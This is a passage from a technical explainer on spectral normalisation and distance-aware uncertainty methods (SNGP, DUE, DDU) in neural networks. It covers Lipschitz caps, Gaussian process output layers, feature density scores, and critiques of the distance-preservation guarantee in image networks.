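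Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself. Applying the convolution does the same thing as multiplying by the huge matrix, and applying a transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already uses to compute gradients, does the same thing as multiplying by the matrix's transpose. The method therefore never has to build the matrix, and it automatically accounts for the kernel's step size and the padding at the edges. Its estimate approaches the true spectral norm from below as the iteration converges. DUE uses this method for kernels larger than 1 by 1.

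For the layer above, one round on the rearranged kernel takes about 0.46 million multiplications, while a round on the convolution takes about 470 million because it applies the kernel at all 1,024 positions. The larger figure is still only about half a per cent of the multiplications in a training update on 128 pictures, if computing gradients takes twice as many multiplications as computing outputs.

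Measured training times suggest that enforcing the bound adds little computation. Gouk and colleagues report a typical increase of a few per cent. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues needed 1 minute 47 seconds per pass through the training data with DUE, against 1 minute 43 seconds for the ordinary network, and the difference includes the time taken by DUE's more elaborate output layer. With the faster approximation, Miyato and colleagues took 10 to 20 per cent longer on CIFAR-10 than with a simpler normalisation. On larger images, their training was almost as fast as with no normalisation, because the amount of computation in a round doesn't depend on image size.

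Spectral normalisation should not slow down prediction, because one can store the rescaled weights. Liu and colleagues nevertheless measured 5.20 milliseconds per image with it and 3.91 without. The difference probably comes from their software or from measurement noise, because in their language experiment, adding spectral normalisation to a network with a Gaussian process output made it slightly faster.

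### Batch normalisation and dropout

Most residual image networks also contain batch normalisation, which can cancel the cap. For each channel $i$, this layer subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset. If spectral normalisation multiplies the preceding weights by 0.142, the standard deviation of their output shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation restores the original scale, so the two layers together compute the same output as they would without the cap.

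Gouk and colleagues describe the usual residual branch as two convolutions, each preceded by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The second batch normalisation can therefore completely undo the cap on the first convolution. The cap on the second convolution does limit the branch, because nothing rescales that convolution's output before it is added to the skip connection, but both batch normalisation layers may already have stretched the difference between two inputs.

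Once training has fixed the means and standard deviations, the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation is

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}}\right| ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of channel $i$. van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these constants in 15 wide residual networks trained without spectral normalisation. Some reached about 12, and 95 per cent of the individual channels had a factor above 1. SNGP leaves batch normalisation alone, so its caps on the convolutions do not bound the branch.

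DUE extends the cap to batch normalisation by treating $\gamma$ like a weight matrix, a method Gouk and colleagues proposed. If the layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds the cap, all the scales shrink by the same factor. For example, if two channels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and both have $\gamma_i = 1$, the layer stretches them by factors of 10 and 1. A cap of 3 multiplies both scales by 0.3, which reduces the factors to 3 and 0.3. The layer then no longer gives every channel the same spread, so the cap interferes with the purpose of batch normalisation.

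The variance of a single batch is noisy, so both groups base this correction on a running average over many batches. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make theirs change slowly because fluctuations can make training unstable. Their extension gives the network a finite upper Lipschitz bound, but with two convolutions and two batch normalisation layers each capped at 3, the bound on $\alpha$ is still $3^4 = 81$.

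Dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, also changes the effective cap. In the original version, when the network makes predictions, it multiplies all entries by the probability of keeping them. With ReLU layers this is equivalent to shrinking the weights, so at a dropout rate of one half, a layer capped at 0.95 has an effective norm of at most 0.475. Gouk and colleagues therefore expect the cap to need raising when dropout is used. They warn against simply dividing it by the probability of keeping an entry, because dropout also affects training in ways that are hard to predict.

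### Choosing the cap

Liu and colleagues recommend tuning $c$ by trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value at which the network predicts as well as it did without a cap. They found that values between 0.95 and 1 were enough for fully connected layers, but convolutions needed higher values. Van Amersfoort and colleagues followed the same procedure and arrived at a cap half as large as Liu's for the same type of image network. The table lists the main papers' values.

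| Paper | Network and data | Capped layers | Cap c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | Discriminators for pictures | All | Norm set to 1 |
| Behrmann and colleagues | Invertible ResNets, CIFAR | Convolutions | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Gouk and colleagues | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | All | 4 |
| Liu and colleagues (2020) | Wide ResNet, CIFAR | Convolutions | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues (2020) | BERT, user requests | One dense layer | 0.95 |
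| van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Convolutions and batch normalisation | 3 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) | Small ResNets, toy and medical data | Dense layers | 0.95 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutions need a looser cap because their method controls the true norm of a convolution imprecisely and because batch normalisation and dropout rescale the layers. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the fact that power iteration underestimates the norm. An underestimate lets the true norm exceed the nominal cap, which should make a small cap less restrictive. A simpler possibility is that useful convolutions have large norms. For example, the kernel of nine ones only blurs a picture, yet its norm is about 9.

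A loose cap can improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Gouk and colleagues raised the accuracy of VGG-19, a network without skip connections, from 64.2 to 70.2 per cent by adding a cap to batch normalisation. A wide residual network improved less, from 78.3 to 79.0 per cent. But on CIFAR-10, a cap of 2 was already too tight for VGG-19 to reach its best accuracy.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also consist of residual blocks. They represent a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. When Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words, they capped only the pooler, a layer after the last block that processes the vector of a classification token. They argue that BERT's original training already makes its features preserve distances well, and that further constraints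 might harm accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy).

The pooler is an ordinary dense layer without a skip connection, so the theorem about residual blocks does not apply to this experiment. Any separation between familiar and unfamiliar sentences must come from BERT's earlier training or the choice of output layer.

Capping every matrix in a transformer would not give a bound either, because of the attention step. There each token $x_i$ collects information from all the others:

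$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, V x_j , \qquad p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors $Qx_i$ and $Kx_j$. The score inside the softmax is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The larger the token vectors, the more a small change in one of them alters the scores.

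For example, suppose each token is a single number, $Q = K = V = 1$, and the tokens are 0, $s$ and $-s$. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three tokens equally and outputs 0. If it changes from 0 to a tiny $\delta$, the weights shift towards $s$, and the output becomes about $(1 + 2s^2)\,\delta/3$. The stretching factor is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, and it grows without limit as $s$ increases, even though every weight matrix has a norm of 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* credits Kim and colleagues (2021) with the general result that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

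Bounded transformers need a different architecture as well as capped weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes models that keep a proven bound throughout training. A small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. At 145 million parameters, a model with a constant below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text, against 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the proven bound to $10^{264}$, which is too large to be useful in practice, though the true constant may be far smaller.

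The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also mattered. Models with spectral normalisation or weight decay reached the same performance at a lower Lipschitz bound when trained with Muon, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, instead of the common AdamW. The bounded models also trained without layer normalisation and two other techniques that usually keep transformer training stable.

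*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proposes an architecture with a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context. When the context is fixed, the output changes by no more than the query token does. These are upper bounds, like those in the 2025 paper, so they don't prevent feature collapse by themselves.

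## How do distance-aware methods turn features into an uncertainty score?

Distance-aware methods combine spectral normalisation with an uncertainty score that depends on how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They need this score because an ordinary softmax output layer computes confidence from the features' distance to the boundary between classes. It can therefore still be confident about an input far from the training data, even when spectral normalisation keeps that input distant in feature space.

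### Why softmax ignores distance from the data

In the earlier example, class A lies around (0, 0), class B lies around (10, 0) and the boundary is at $x_1 = 5$. This time the feature extractor is $h(x) = x$, which preserves every distance, but the output layer still gives class A the probability $1/(1 + e^{x_1 - 5})$. At (0, 100) the confidence is 99.3 per cent, the same as when the features collapsed. At (−100, 0), which is just as far from class A, the probability of class B is below $10^{-45}$, so the network is far more confident there than among its training examples.

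The same happens with any linear output layer. The gap between two logits is a linear function of the features, so if the features move outwards in a straight line, the gap eventually grows in proportion to the distance travelled, unless the line runs parallel to the boundary. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches one. Preserving distances can even make overconfidence worse. If the feature extractor collapsed (−100, 0) onto the centre of class A, the classifier would give that point a probability of only 99.3 per cent for class A.

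Liu and colleagues show the effect on the two-moons data in their 2022 paper. Spectral normalisation improved the features of a residual network, but with an ordinary output layer the network remained highly confident far from the training data. An ensemble of ten unconstrained networks was also overconfident there. They accept distance from the decision boundary as a suitable measure when every test input resembles the training data and the aim is to find the ambiguous ones. Distance from the data matters when unfamiliar inputs are likely.

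### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness by treating prediction as a game against nature. They divide the input space into a familiar region, where all the training data come from, and an unseen region. They judge predictions over both by a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Calibration alone is too weak a standard, because a model that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated.

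The training data carry no information about labels in the unseen region, so nature may choose any labels there. The model should then minimise its loss under nature's worst choice. With $K$ classes, the solution is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unseen}) .$$

The model should trust what it has learned on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability on unseen ones.

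The uniform part is easy to check for the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If the true class is $y$, the loss is

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - 2p_y + 1 .$$

The average of this loss over the $K$ possible labels is $\sum_k p_k^2 - 2/K + 1$, which is at least $1 - 1/K$ and reaches that minimum only when all the probabilities are equal. The loss for the worst-case label is at least as large as this average, so no prediction can guarantee a smaller loss than the uniform one. With two classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 0.5 whatever the label. A 90:10 prediction has a loss of 0.02 if it is right and 1.62 if it is wrong.

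Liu and colleagues argue that to estimate $P(\text{familiar})$, a model needs a good measure of how far the input lies from the training data. They call a model distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, is a monotonic function of the average distance between the input and the training data.

They prove the result about the uniform prediction, but they give only a plausibility argument that distance awareness is a necessary condition for the optimal solution. A model could in principle recognise familiar inputs by other means, such as a feature that marks the domain. Their definition also gives odd results. Suppose all of class A's examples are at (0, 0) and class B has the same number, all at (10, 0). The midpoint and (0, 0) are both an average distance of 5 from the data, so the definition requires the same uncertainty at both. The 2020 version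 averages squared distances, which gives 25 for the midpoint and 50 for (0, 0). Uncertainty that grew with this quantity would be lower in the gap than at the training examples. Distance to the nearest examples would support the argument better.

The strongest assumption is that, in the unseen region, nature is adversarial and all classes are semantically distinct, as a footnote in the 2022 paper explains. For a model that predicts types of cancer, this would mean the true answer is always a different cancer requiring a completely different treatment. According to the same footnote, real unseen inputs are often less adversarial. If a classifier trained to recognise trucks receives a pickup truck, "truck" is a sensible answer, but a uniform prediction gives it no more probability than any other class.

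The argument also requires the true label to be one of the $K$ classes. Under a semantic shift none of them is correct, so the scoring rule has no true label to compare with the prediction. A uniform prediction is still a reasonable way to signal doubt, but the theorem doesn't prove it optimal in this case.

### A Gaussian process with one training point

A Gaussian process treats the function it learns as random. Before training, the function's value at every point has mean 0 and some prior variance, here 1. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points correlate, and the correlation fades with distance. Each training example therefore reduces the variance nearby and leaves it almost unchanged far away.

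For a test point with features $z$, the remaining variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(z) = 1 - k_z^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_z ,$$

where $k_z$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the training features, $K$ contains those among the training features, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the observations. With one training point, the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$ and a noise variance of 0.1, this reduces to

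$$\mathrm{var} = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the test point and the training point in feature space.

| Feature distance d | Kernel value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.00 |

An unfamiliar input at distance 3 from the training point keeps nearly all of its prior variance. If feature collapse moves the same input to distance 0.1, the variance falls to 0.10, almost as low as at the training point. The variance formula is still correct, but collapse has made the distance it uses too small.

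The predicted value also falls toward zero with distance. If the training point has the value 1, the prediction is 0.90 at distance 0.1 and 0.01 at distance 3. When a Gaussian process produces the logits, they return to zero far from the data, so softmax gives every class the same probability, as the minimax solution requires.

In this example, a variance above 0.9 requires a feature distance of about 1.5. For a residual network with 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, the lower bound guarantees that distance for inputs at least 5.3 apart. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee requires inputs to be about 6,100 apart. A kernel that decays over shorter distances would react to smaller differences, but it would also assign low similarity to members of the same class.

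This formula can't be used directly in a large classifier for two reasons. First, the matrix $K$ has one row and one column per training example, which makes 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Second, class labels don't fit the assumption of Gaussian noise, so the exact posterior has no closed form. SNGP and DUE approximate the posterior in different ways.

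### SNGP

SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, replaces the kernel with a fixed set of $D$ random cosine waves, called random Fourier features:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(W h(x) + b\big).$$

The program draws the entries of $W$ from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never changes them. The product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ is an average of $D$ terms of the form $2\cos a \cos a'$, which equals $\cos(a - a') + \cos(a + a')$. The first part averages to $e^{-d^2/2}$, the kernel from the example, and the second part averages to zero because of the random offset. With the 1,024 waves that Liu and colleagues use, the approximate kernel value for two distant points fluctuates around zero by about 0.03.

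The logit for class $k$ is $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$, where the weights $\beta_k$ are the only part of the output layer that training adjusts. The Gaussian process has thus become a linear model with $D$ weights per class. To express how uncertain these weights are, SNGP uses a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. With a prior variance of 1, as in the 2020 paper, the covariance $\Sigma_k$ and the variance of the logit are

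$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top , \qquad \mathrm{var}_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x) ,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ on training example $i$. The program accumulates the sum during the last pass through the training data, so a prediction still takes only one run of the network.

Each example makes the model more certain about inputs with similar features. Its weight, $p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})$, is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. One example with a predicted probability of 0.5 for each of two classes lowers the variance at its own position from 1 to $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Five thousand identical examples, each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, have a combined weight of 5 and lower it to 0.17. SNGP's variance therefore depends on the number of nearby examples and the network's confidence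 in them, as well as on distance.

To obtain class probabilities, SNGP either averages softmax outputs over random samples of the logits or uses the approximation

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logits}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\mathrm{var}(x)}}\right).$$

The variance alone lowers confidence only a little. In the two-class case with a single logit of 5, confidence falls from 99.3 to 98.6 per cent when the variance is 1, and to about 90 per cent when it is 10. For confidence to fall to near 50 per cent, the logit itself must return towards zero, as it does far from the data in a Gaussian process.

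To detect unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues used the largest of these adjusted probabilities as the score, with a low value indicating an unfamiliar one. The score combines distance from the boundary, through the logits, with distance from the data, through the variance, which is also available separately.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate a drawback of the fixed number of weights in a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low as among the data, because enough examples determine every weight. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues found that SNGP's output layer closely followed an exact Gaussian process, apart from some ripples, whereas an inducing-point approximation, the kind used in DUE, didn't return to zero away from the data. Each approximation can therefore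 fail in a simple problem, and neither test shows which failure matters more for image features.

### DUE

DUE, short for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation, keeps the original kernel but summarises the training set with a small number of artificial points in feature space, called inducing points. Training determines their positions and a normal distribution for the function values $u$ at those positions. If $S$ is the covariance of that distribution, $K_Z$ contains the kernel values among the inducing points and $k_x$ those between $h(x)$ and the inducing points, the variance of a logit, for a prior variance of 1, is

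$$\mathrm{var}(x) = 1 - k_x^\top K_Z^{-1}(K_Z - S)K_Z^{-1}k_x .$$

Far from every inducing point, $k_x$ approaches zero and the variance returns to 1, however many training examples there were. With a single inducing point placed on the training point and $S = 1/11$, the formula becomes $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.1$, exactly as in the earlier example.

DUE trains the output layer and the feature extractor together by maximising

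$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big),$$

where $f_i$ stands for the logits of example $i$. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the learned distribution $q(u)$ for departing from the prior $p(u)$. As the first section explained, an objective of this kind can encourage the feature extractor to draw points together, so DUE constrains it with spectral normalisation and residual connections.

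Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Using 1,000 instead made no significant difference to accuracy or to the likelihood of the test labels. However, both measures concern familiar images, and van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that test likelihood is not useful for detecting feature collapse.

In regression, DUE uses the variance as its uncertainty score. One application predicts how much a medical treatment would benefit an individual and refers the most uncertain cases to an expert. When van Amersfoort and colleagues referred the most uncertain 10 per cent, the average error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they chose the cases at random. They didn't include DUE without spectral normalisation in this comparison, so it supports using the variance but doesn't show whether the normalisation helps.

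In classification, DUE draws 32 samples of the logits, averages the resulting softmax probabilities and reports the entropy of the average. Only the output layer has to run 32 times.

### What predictive entropy mixes together

The entropy of averaged predictions rises with both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues use a standard identity to separate the two:

$$\underbrace{H[\text{average prediction}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I[\text{label}; \text{model}]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{average } H[\text{prediction}]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

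The epistemic term, the mutual information between the label and the model, measures how much the sampled predictions disagree. If every sample gives an ambiguous digit a 50:50 prediction, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For an unfamiliar picture, half the samples might give 100:0 and the other half 0:100. The average is also 50:50, so the total entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. A detector that uses total entropy therefore gives both inputs the same score.

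Under the minimax ideal, an unfamiliar input gets the same uniform prediction that a perfectly ambiguous input should get, so the prediction alone can't distinguish the two. This does no harm if both inputs should go to a human. It matters in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next, because labelling more ambiguous pictures does little to improve the network.

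It is less clear whether SNGP can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes SNGP's output as a multivariate normal distribution from which many logit vectors can be drawn, and the identity requires such samples. Mukhoti and colleagues object that a proper separation also requires the covariance between the logits of different classes, which SNGP doesn't model. Sampling each class's logit independently still gives a value for the epistemic term, but that value ignores any correlation between classes.

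### DDU

DDU, short for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, avoids the problem by using two separate scores. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer. After training, one further pass through the training data gives the features of every example, and for each class $c$ the method computes their mean $\mu_c$, their covariance $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share of the data $\pi_c$. The density at a new feature vector $z = h(x)$ is

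$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

a sum of one Gaussian per class. A low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. Only if the density is high enough does DDU turn to the softmax entropy, which then measures how ambiguous the input is. The threshold can come from the training data, so the method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The sample code in the paper's appendix has this comparison the wrong way round and flags high densities, in contradiction to the algorithm printed with it.

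Suppose there is one class, and its features are modelled by a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. At distance $d$ from the centre of the class, the log density is $d^2/2$ lower than at the centre. This difference is 0.005 at distance 0.1, 4.5 at distance 3 and 5,000 at distance 100. The log density keeps falling as distance grows, whereas the variance of the Gaussian process is almost constant beyond a distance of 3. Neither score can detect an unfamiliar input if feature collapse gives it the same features as the training data.

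The same Gaussians could supply class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the best fit for the density does not necessarily give well-calibrated probabilities. DDU therefore keeps softmax for classification.

The covariance matrices can lack an inverse or be very large. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the 640 features of a typical wide residual network, so the estimated covariance has no inverse and computing the density requires some correction. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the matrices together contain about 4.2 billion numbers. Liu and colleagues think such methods need too much computation with so many classes, although Mukhoti and colleagues applied DDU to ImageNet.

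An active-learning experiment shows the benefit of separating the scores. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and used each method to choose more from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70 per cent accuracy after 240 labels with DDU's density, but never exceeded about 50 per cent with softmax entropy. SNGP also did much worse than DDU. Density also did poorly when computed from the features of a VGG-16 network, which has neither skip connections nor spectral normalisation, so the features matter as well as the score. However, these networks again differ in architecture as well as in spectral normalisation.

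The table summarises the scores that the three methods use for unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Output layer | Score | Separates unfamiliar from ambiguous inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Gaussian process with random features | Largest adjusted probability | No |
| DUE, classification | Gaussian process with inducing points | Entropy of the average prediction | No |
| DUE, regression | Gaussian process with inducing points | Variance | Yes, if the noise term is left out |
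| DDU | Softmax, plus one Gaussian per class | Feature density | Yes |

### The two-moons demonstration

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the combined effect of features and output layer with three networks trained on two moons. They plot the entropy of each network's prediction across the plane:

- A residual network with softmax was certain everywhere except along the boundary between the crescents.
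- A Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network remained certain far from the data.
- DUE was certain on the crescents and uncertain both between them and away from them.

The unconstrained network in the second case lacked both residual connections and spectral normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. Liu and colleagues isolated it in their two-moons experiment by using the same residual architecture with and without spectral normalisation. Adding the cap made the overconfident Gaussian process model from the first section uncertain away from the data.

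The worst-case guarantee can't explain the result even here. DUE's network had four layers and a cap of 0.95. If each layer is a residual block, the network is guaranteed to preserve only $0.05^4$, or about six millionths, of the distance between two inputs.

Two moons is also an unusually easy case for the method. Each input has only two coordinates, ordinary distance in the plane is the distance that matters, and the network expands the two coordinates to 128 features, so it doesn't have to discard any information. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features and usually has a much looser cap. The demonstration illustrates how the method should work, but it isn't evidence that the method works on images.

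## Does the guarantee hold in the image networks people use?

The guarantee that distinct inputs stay apart fails in the image networks that SNGP, DUE and DDU rely on. These networks turn thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, which no continuous function can do without mapping some different inputs to the same features. They also usually cap spectral norms at a value between 3 and 6, but the bound gives a positive minimum distance only if each residual branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Smith and colleagues pointed out both problems in 2021 and proposed a different explanation of why the methods seem to work, one that concerns only the coarse structure of an image.

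### Why fewer dimensions force some inputs together

Smith and colleagues prove that a function that maps $n$ numbers to fewer than $n$ numbers can't be bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound would make the function continuous, and the lower bound would make it send different inputs to different outputs. A theorem that Brouwer proved in 1911 implies that no such function can have both properties. The same result holds on any open region, however small, so every neighbourhood of every picture contains two different inputs with identical features. Smith and colleagues claim only that the papers on uncertainty had overlooked this result, not that the mathematics is new.

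Brouwer's theorem doesn't help to find inputs that are far apart and still have nearly the same features. A less formal argument does. It uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives, which describes how the features respond to a small change $t$ in the input:

$$h(x + t) \approx h(x) + J(x)\,t .$$

For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian $J(x)$ has 640 rows and 3,072 columns. Its null space, the set of directions $t$ with $J(x)\,t = 0$, therefore has at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 dimensions. A small step in one of these directions changes the features only in proportion to the square of the step's length.

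If we take $n$ steps of length $\varepsilon$, recomputing the null space after each and choosing directions that don't cancel one another, the input moves a distance of order $n\varepsilon$, while the features change by order $n\varepsilon^2$. As the steps get shorter and more numerous with $n\varepsilon$ fixed, the input travels just as far but the change in the features shrinks towards zero.

For example, let $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which turns two numbers into one. The null direction at any point is perpendicular to the line from the origin. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction raises $h$ by exactly $\varepsilon^2$. Starting from (1, 0), ten steps of 0.1 raise $h$ from 1 to 1.1, while a thousand steps of 0.001 raise it only to 1.001. Both walks end about 0.96 from (1, 0).

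Spectral normalisation can't remove the null space, because it limits only how much a layer stretches its input. In a standard wide residual network, each strided layer (one that reduces the picture's height and width) discards information about its own input. But the first group of blocks expands the picture from 3,072 numbers to 163,840, and the last group produces 40,960, in 640 channels of 8 by 8 positions. The network then averages each channel over its 64 positions to obtain the 640 features. This averaging is the first step where the count falls below 3,072, so it is the only step where the count of dimensions alone forces two pictures to collide.

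A block that reduces the dimension of the representation has to compute $s(x) + g(x)$ instead of $x + g(x)$, where $s$ maps the input to the smaller dimension. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) notes that the SNGP work had not explored how to preserve distances in this case, and tries two choices of $s$: a dense layer with spectral normalisation and a singular value decomposition. A dense layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, however tightly its spectral norm is bounded. A singular value decomposition can keep the directions in which the training data vary most, which protects distances among familiar inputs. But it erases differences in the directions it drops, and an unfamiliar input may be unusual in those directions.

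### The reply that data lie near a surface

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a classifier may never receive them. If real pictures lie near a surface with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, a network could in principle preserve distances on that surface while discarding the other dimensions. For example, if all the data points in a three-dimensional room lie on the floor, their height is always zero, and dropping that coordinate preserves every distance between them.

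Such a surface can also be curved. For a smooth, closed surface of $d$ dimensions, Whitney's embedding theorem implies that almost every linear projection onto $2d + 1$ coordinates maps distinct points to distinct points, so 640 features would be enough for a surface of up to 319 dimensions.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues remarked only in general terms that distances could be nearly preserved even after "significant dimensionality reduction", and their proposition about residual networks did not require the input and the features to have equal dimensions. Their more careful 2022 version adds this condition to the proposition and the word "approximately" to the section heading. Citing Smith's group, they call strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. Yet later in the same paper they still credit spectral normalisation with a "global" guarantee for the entire input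 space, although their proposition gives this guarantee only for networks that keep the dimension constant.

Both versions include the remark about dimensionality reduction, and the 2022 paper supports it with work by Blum on random projections. A random projection that keeps enough coordinates will, with high probability, roughly preserve the distances within a fixed, finite set of points. But a trained classifier isn't a random projection, because the labels influence what it keeps.

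Liu and colleagues develop the surface argument in the closing discussion of their 2022 paper, where they distinguish the pixel distance between two inputs from the semantic distance along the data surface. They prove that if the features preserve pixel distance, they also preserve semantic distance, with looser constants that depend on how much the two distances differ for each pair. If a dog and a cat have a pixel distance of 1 but a semantic distance of 100, the lower factor for that pair falls to a hundredth of $L_1$. The proposition therefore gives no single minimum that holds for all pairs. It also assumes that the features preserve pixel distance, which is the point in dispute.

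A proof would have to show that the trained network preserves distances on the surface, and that the surface includes the unfamiliar inputs. If the surface contains only familiar data, an unfamiliar input can lie off it and have the same features as a point on it, like the point 100 units above the floor in the earlier example and the point directly below. If the surface contains pictures of every kind, the network has to preserve distances even on parts not covered by the training data. Neither a positive null-space dimension nor Whitney's theorem settles whether it does.

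### Caps above 1

A cap of 3 or 6 would give no guarantee even in a network that never changed dimension. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, describes the choice of cap as a compromise between preserving distances and learning complex functions. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) keeps both $\alpha$ and the cap below 1, within the range the theorem covers.

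### The account based on frequencies

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that could hold in real networks. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or the edges of letters. Smith and colleagues argue that residual networks preserve the low-frequency part of the distance between two pictures.

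Their argument begins with the strided convolution, the usual way of shrinking an image inside a network. A convolution with a stride of 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second row and column. The ordinary convolution can be part of a well-behaved residual block, so one can treat dropping the pixels as a separate, fixed operation and ask which differences remain afterwards.

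Dropping pixels makes some waves indistinguishable, an effect known as aliasing. For example, the row of pixels (1, −1, 1, −1), which alternates as fast as possible, and the constant row (1, 1, 1, 1) both become (1, 1) when every second pixel is dropped. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour before dropping any prevents this collision, because the first row becomes all zeros and the second remains all ones. Zhang's BlurPool, used in the paper, is a filter of this kind.

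The filter changes which inputs collide, but doesn't reduce the amount of collapse. Halving the number of values sends a whole space of inputs to each output with or without the filter, and with it the alternating row collides with a row of zeros. The filter keeps coarse structure and removes the fine detail that could otherwise be mistaken for it. After shrinking by a factor of $D$ in each direction, the network can still distinguish frequencies up to $1/D$ of the original maximum. For example, two steps with a stride of 2 leave the lowest quarter.

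The remaining question is whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences before the pixels are lost. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and batch normalisation rescales a whole channel, so neither turns one frequency into another. The ReLU mixes frequencies because it multiplies the picture by a mask that is 1 where the values are positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two pictures pixel by pixel convolves their frequency spectra, so each wave in the picture spreads to other frequencies.

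Smith and colleagues argue that this spreading is harmless if the low-frequency band dominates the difference between the two pictures, meaning that it contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. Spreading then takes more out of the low band than it brings in, so the ReLU can't increase the low-frequency distance. If the branch also has a Lipschitz constant below 1, its low-frequency output differs by at most some fraction $L < 1$ of the low-frequency difference in its input. The triangle inequality then gives

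$$\|H f(x) - H f(x')\| \;\ge\; (1 - L)\,\|Hx - Hx'\| ,$$

where $H$ is a filter that removes all high frequencies. This is the earlier bound for residual blocks, restricted to coarse structure.

### A gap in the theorem

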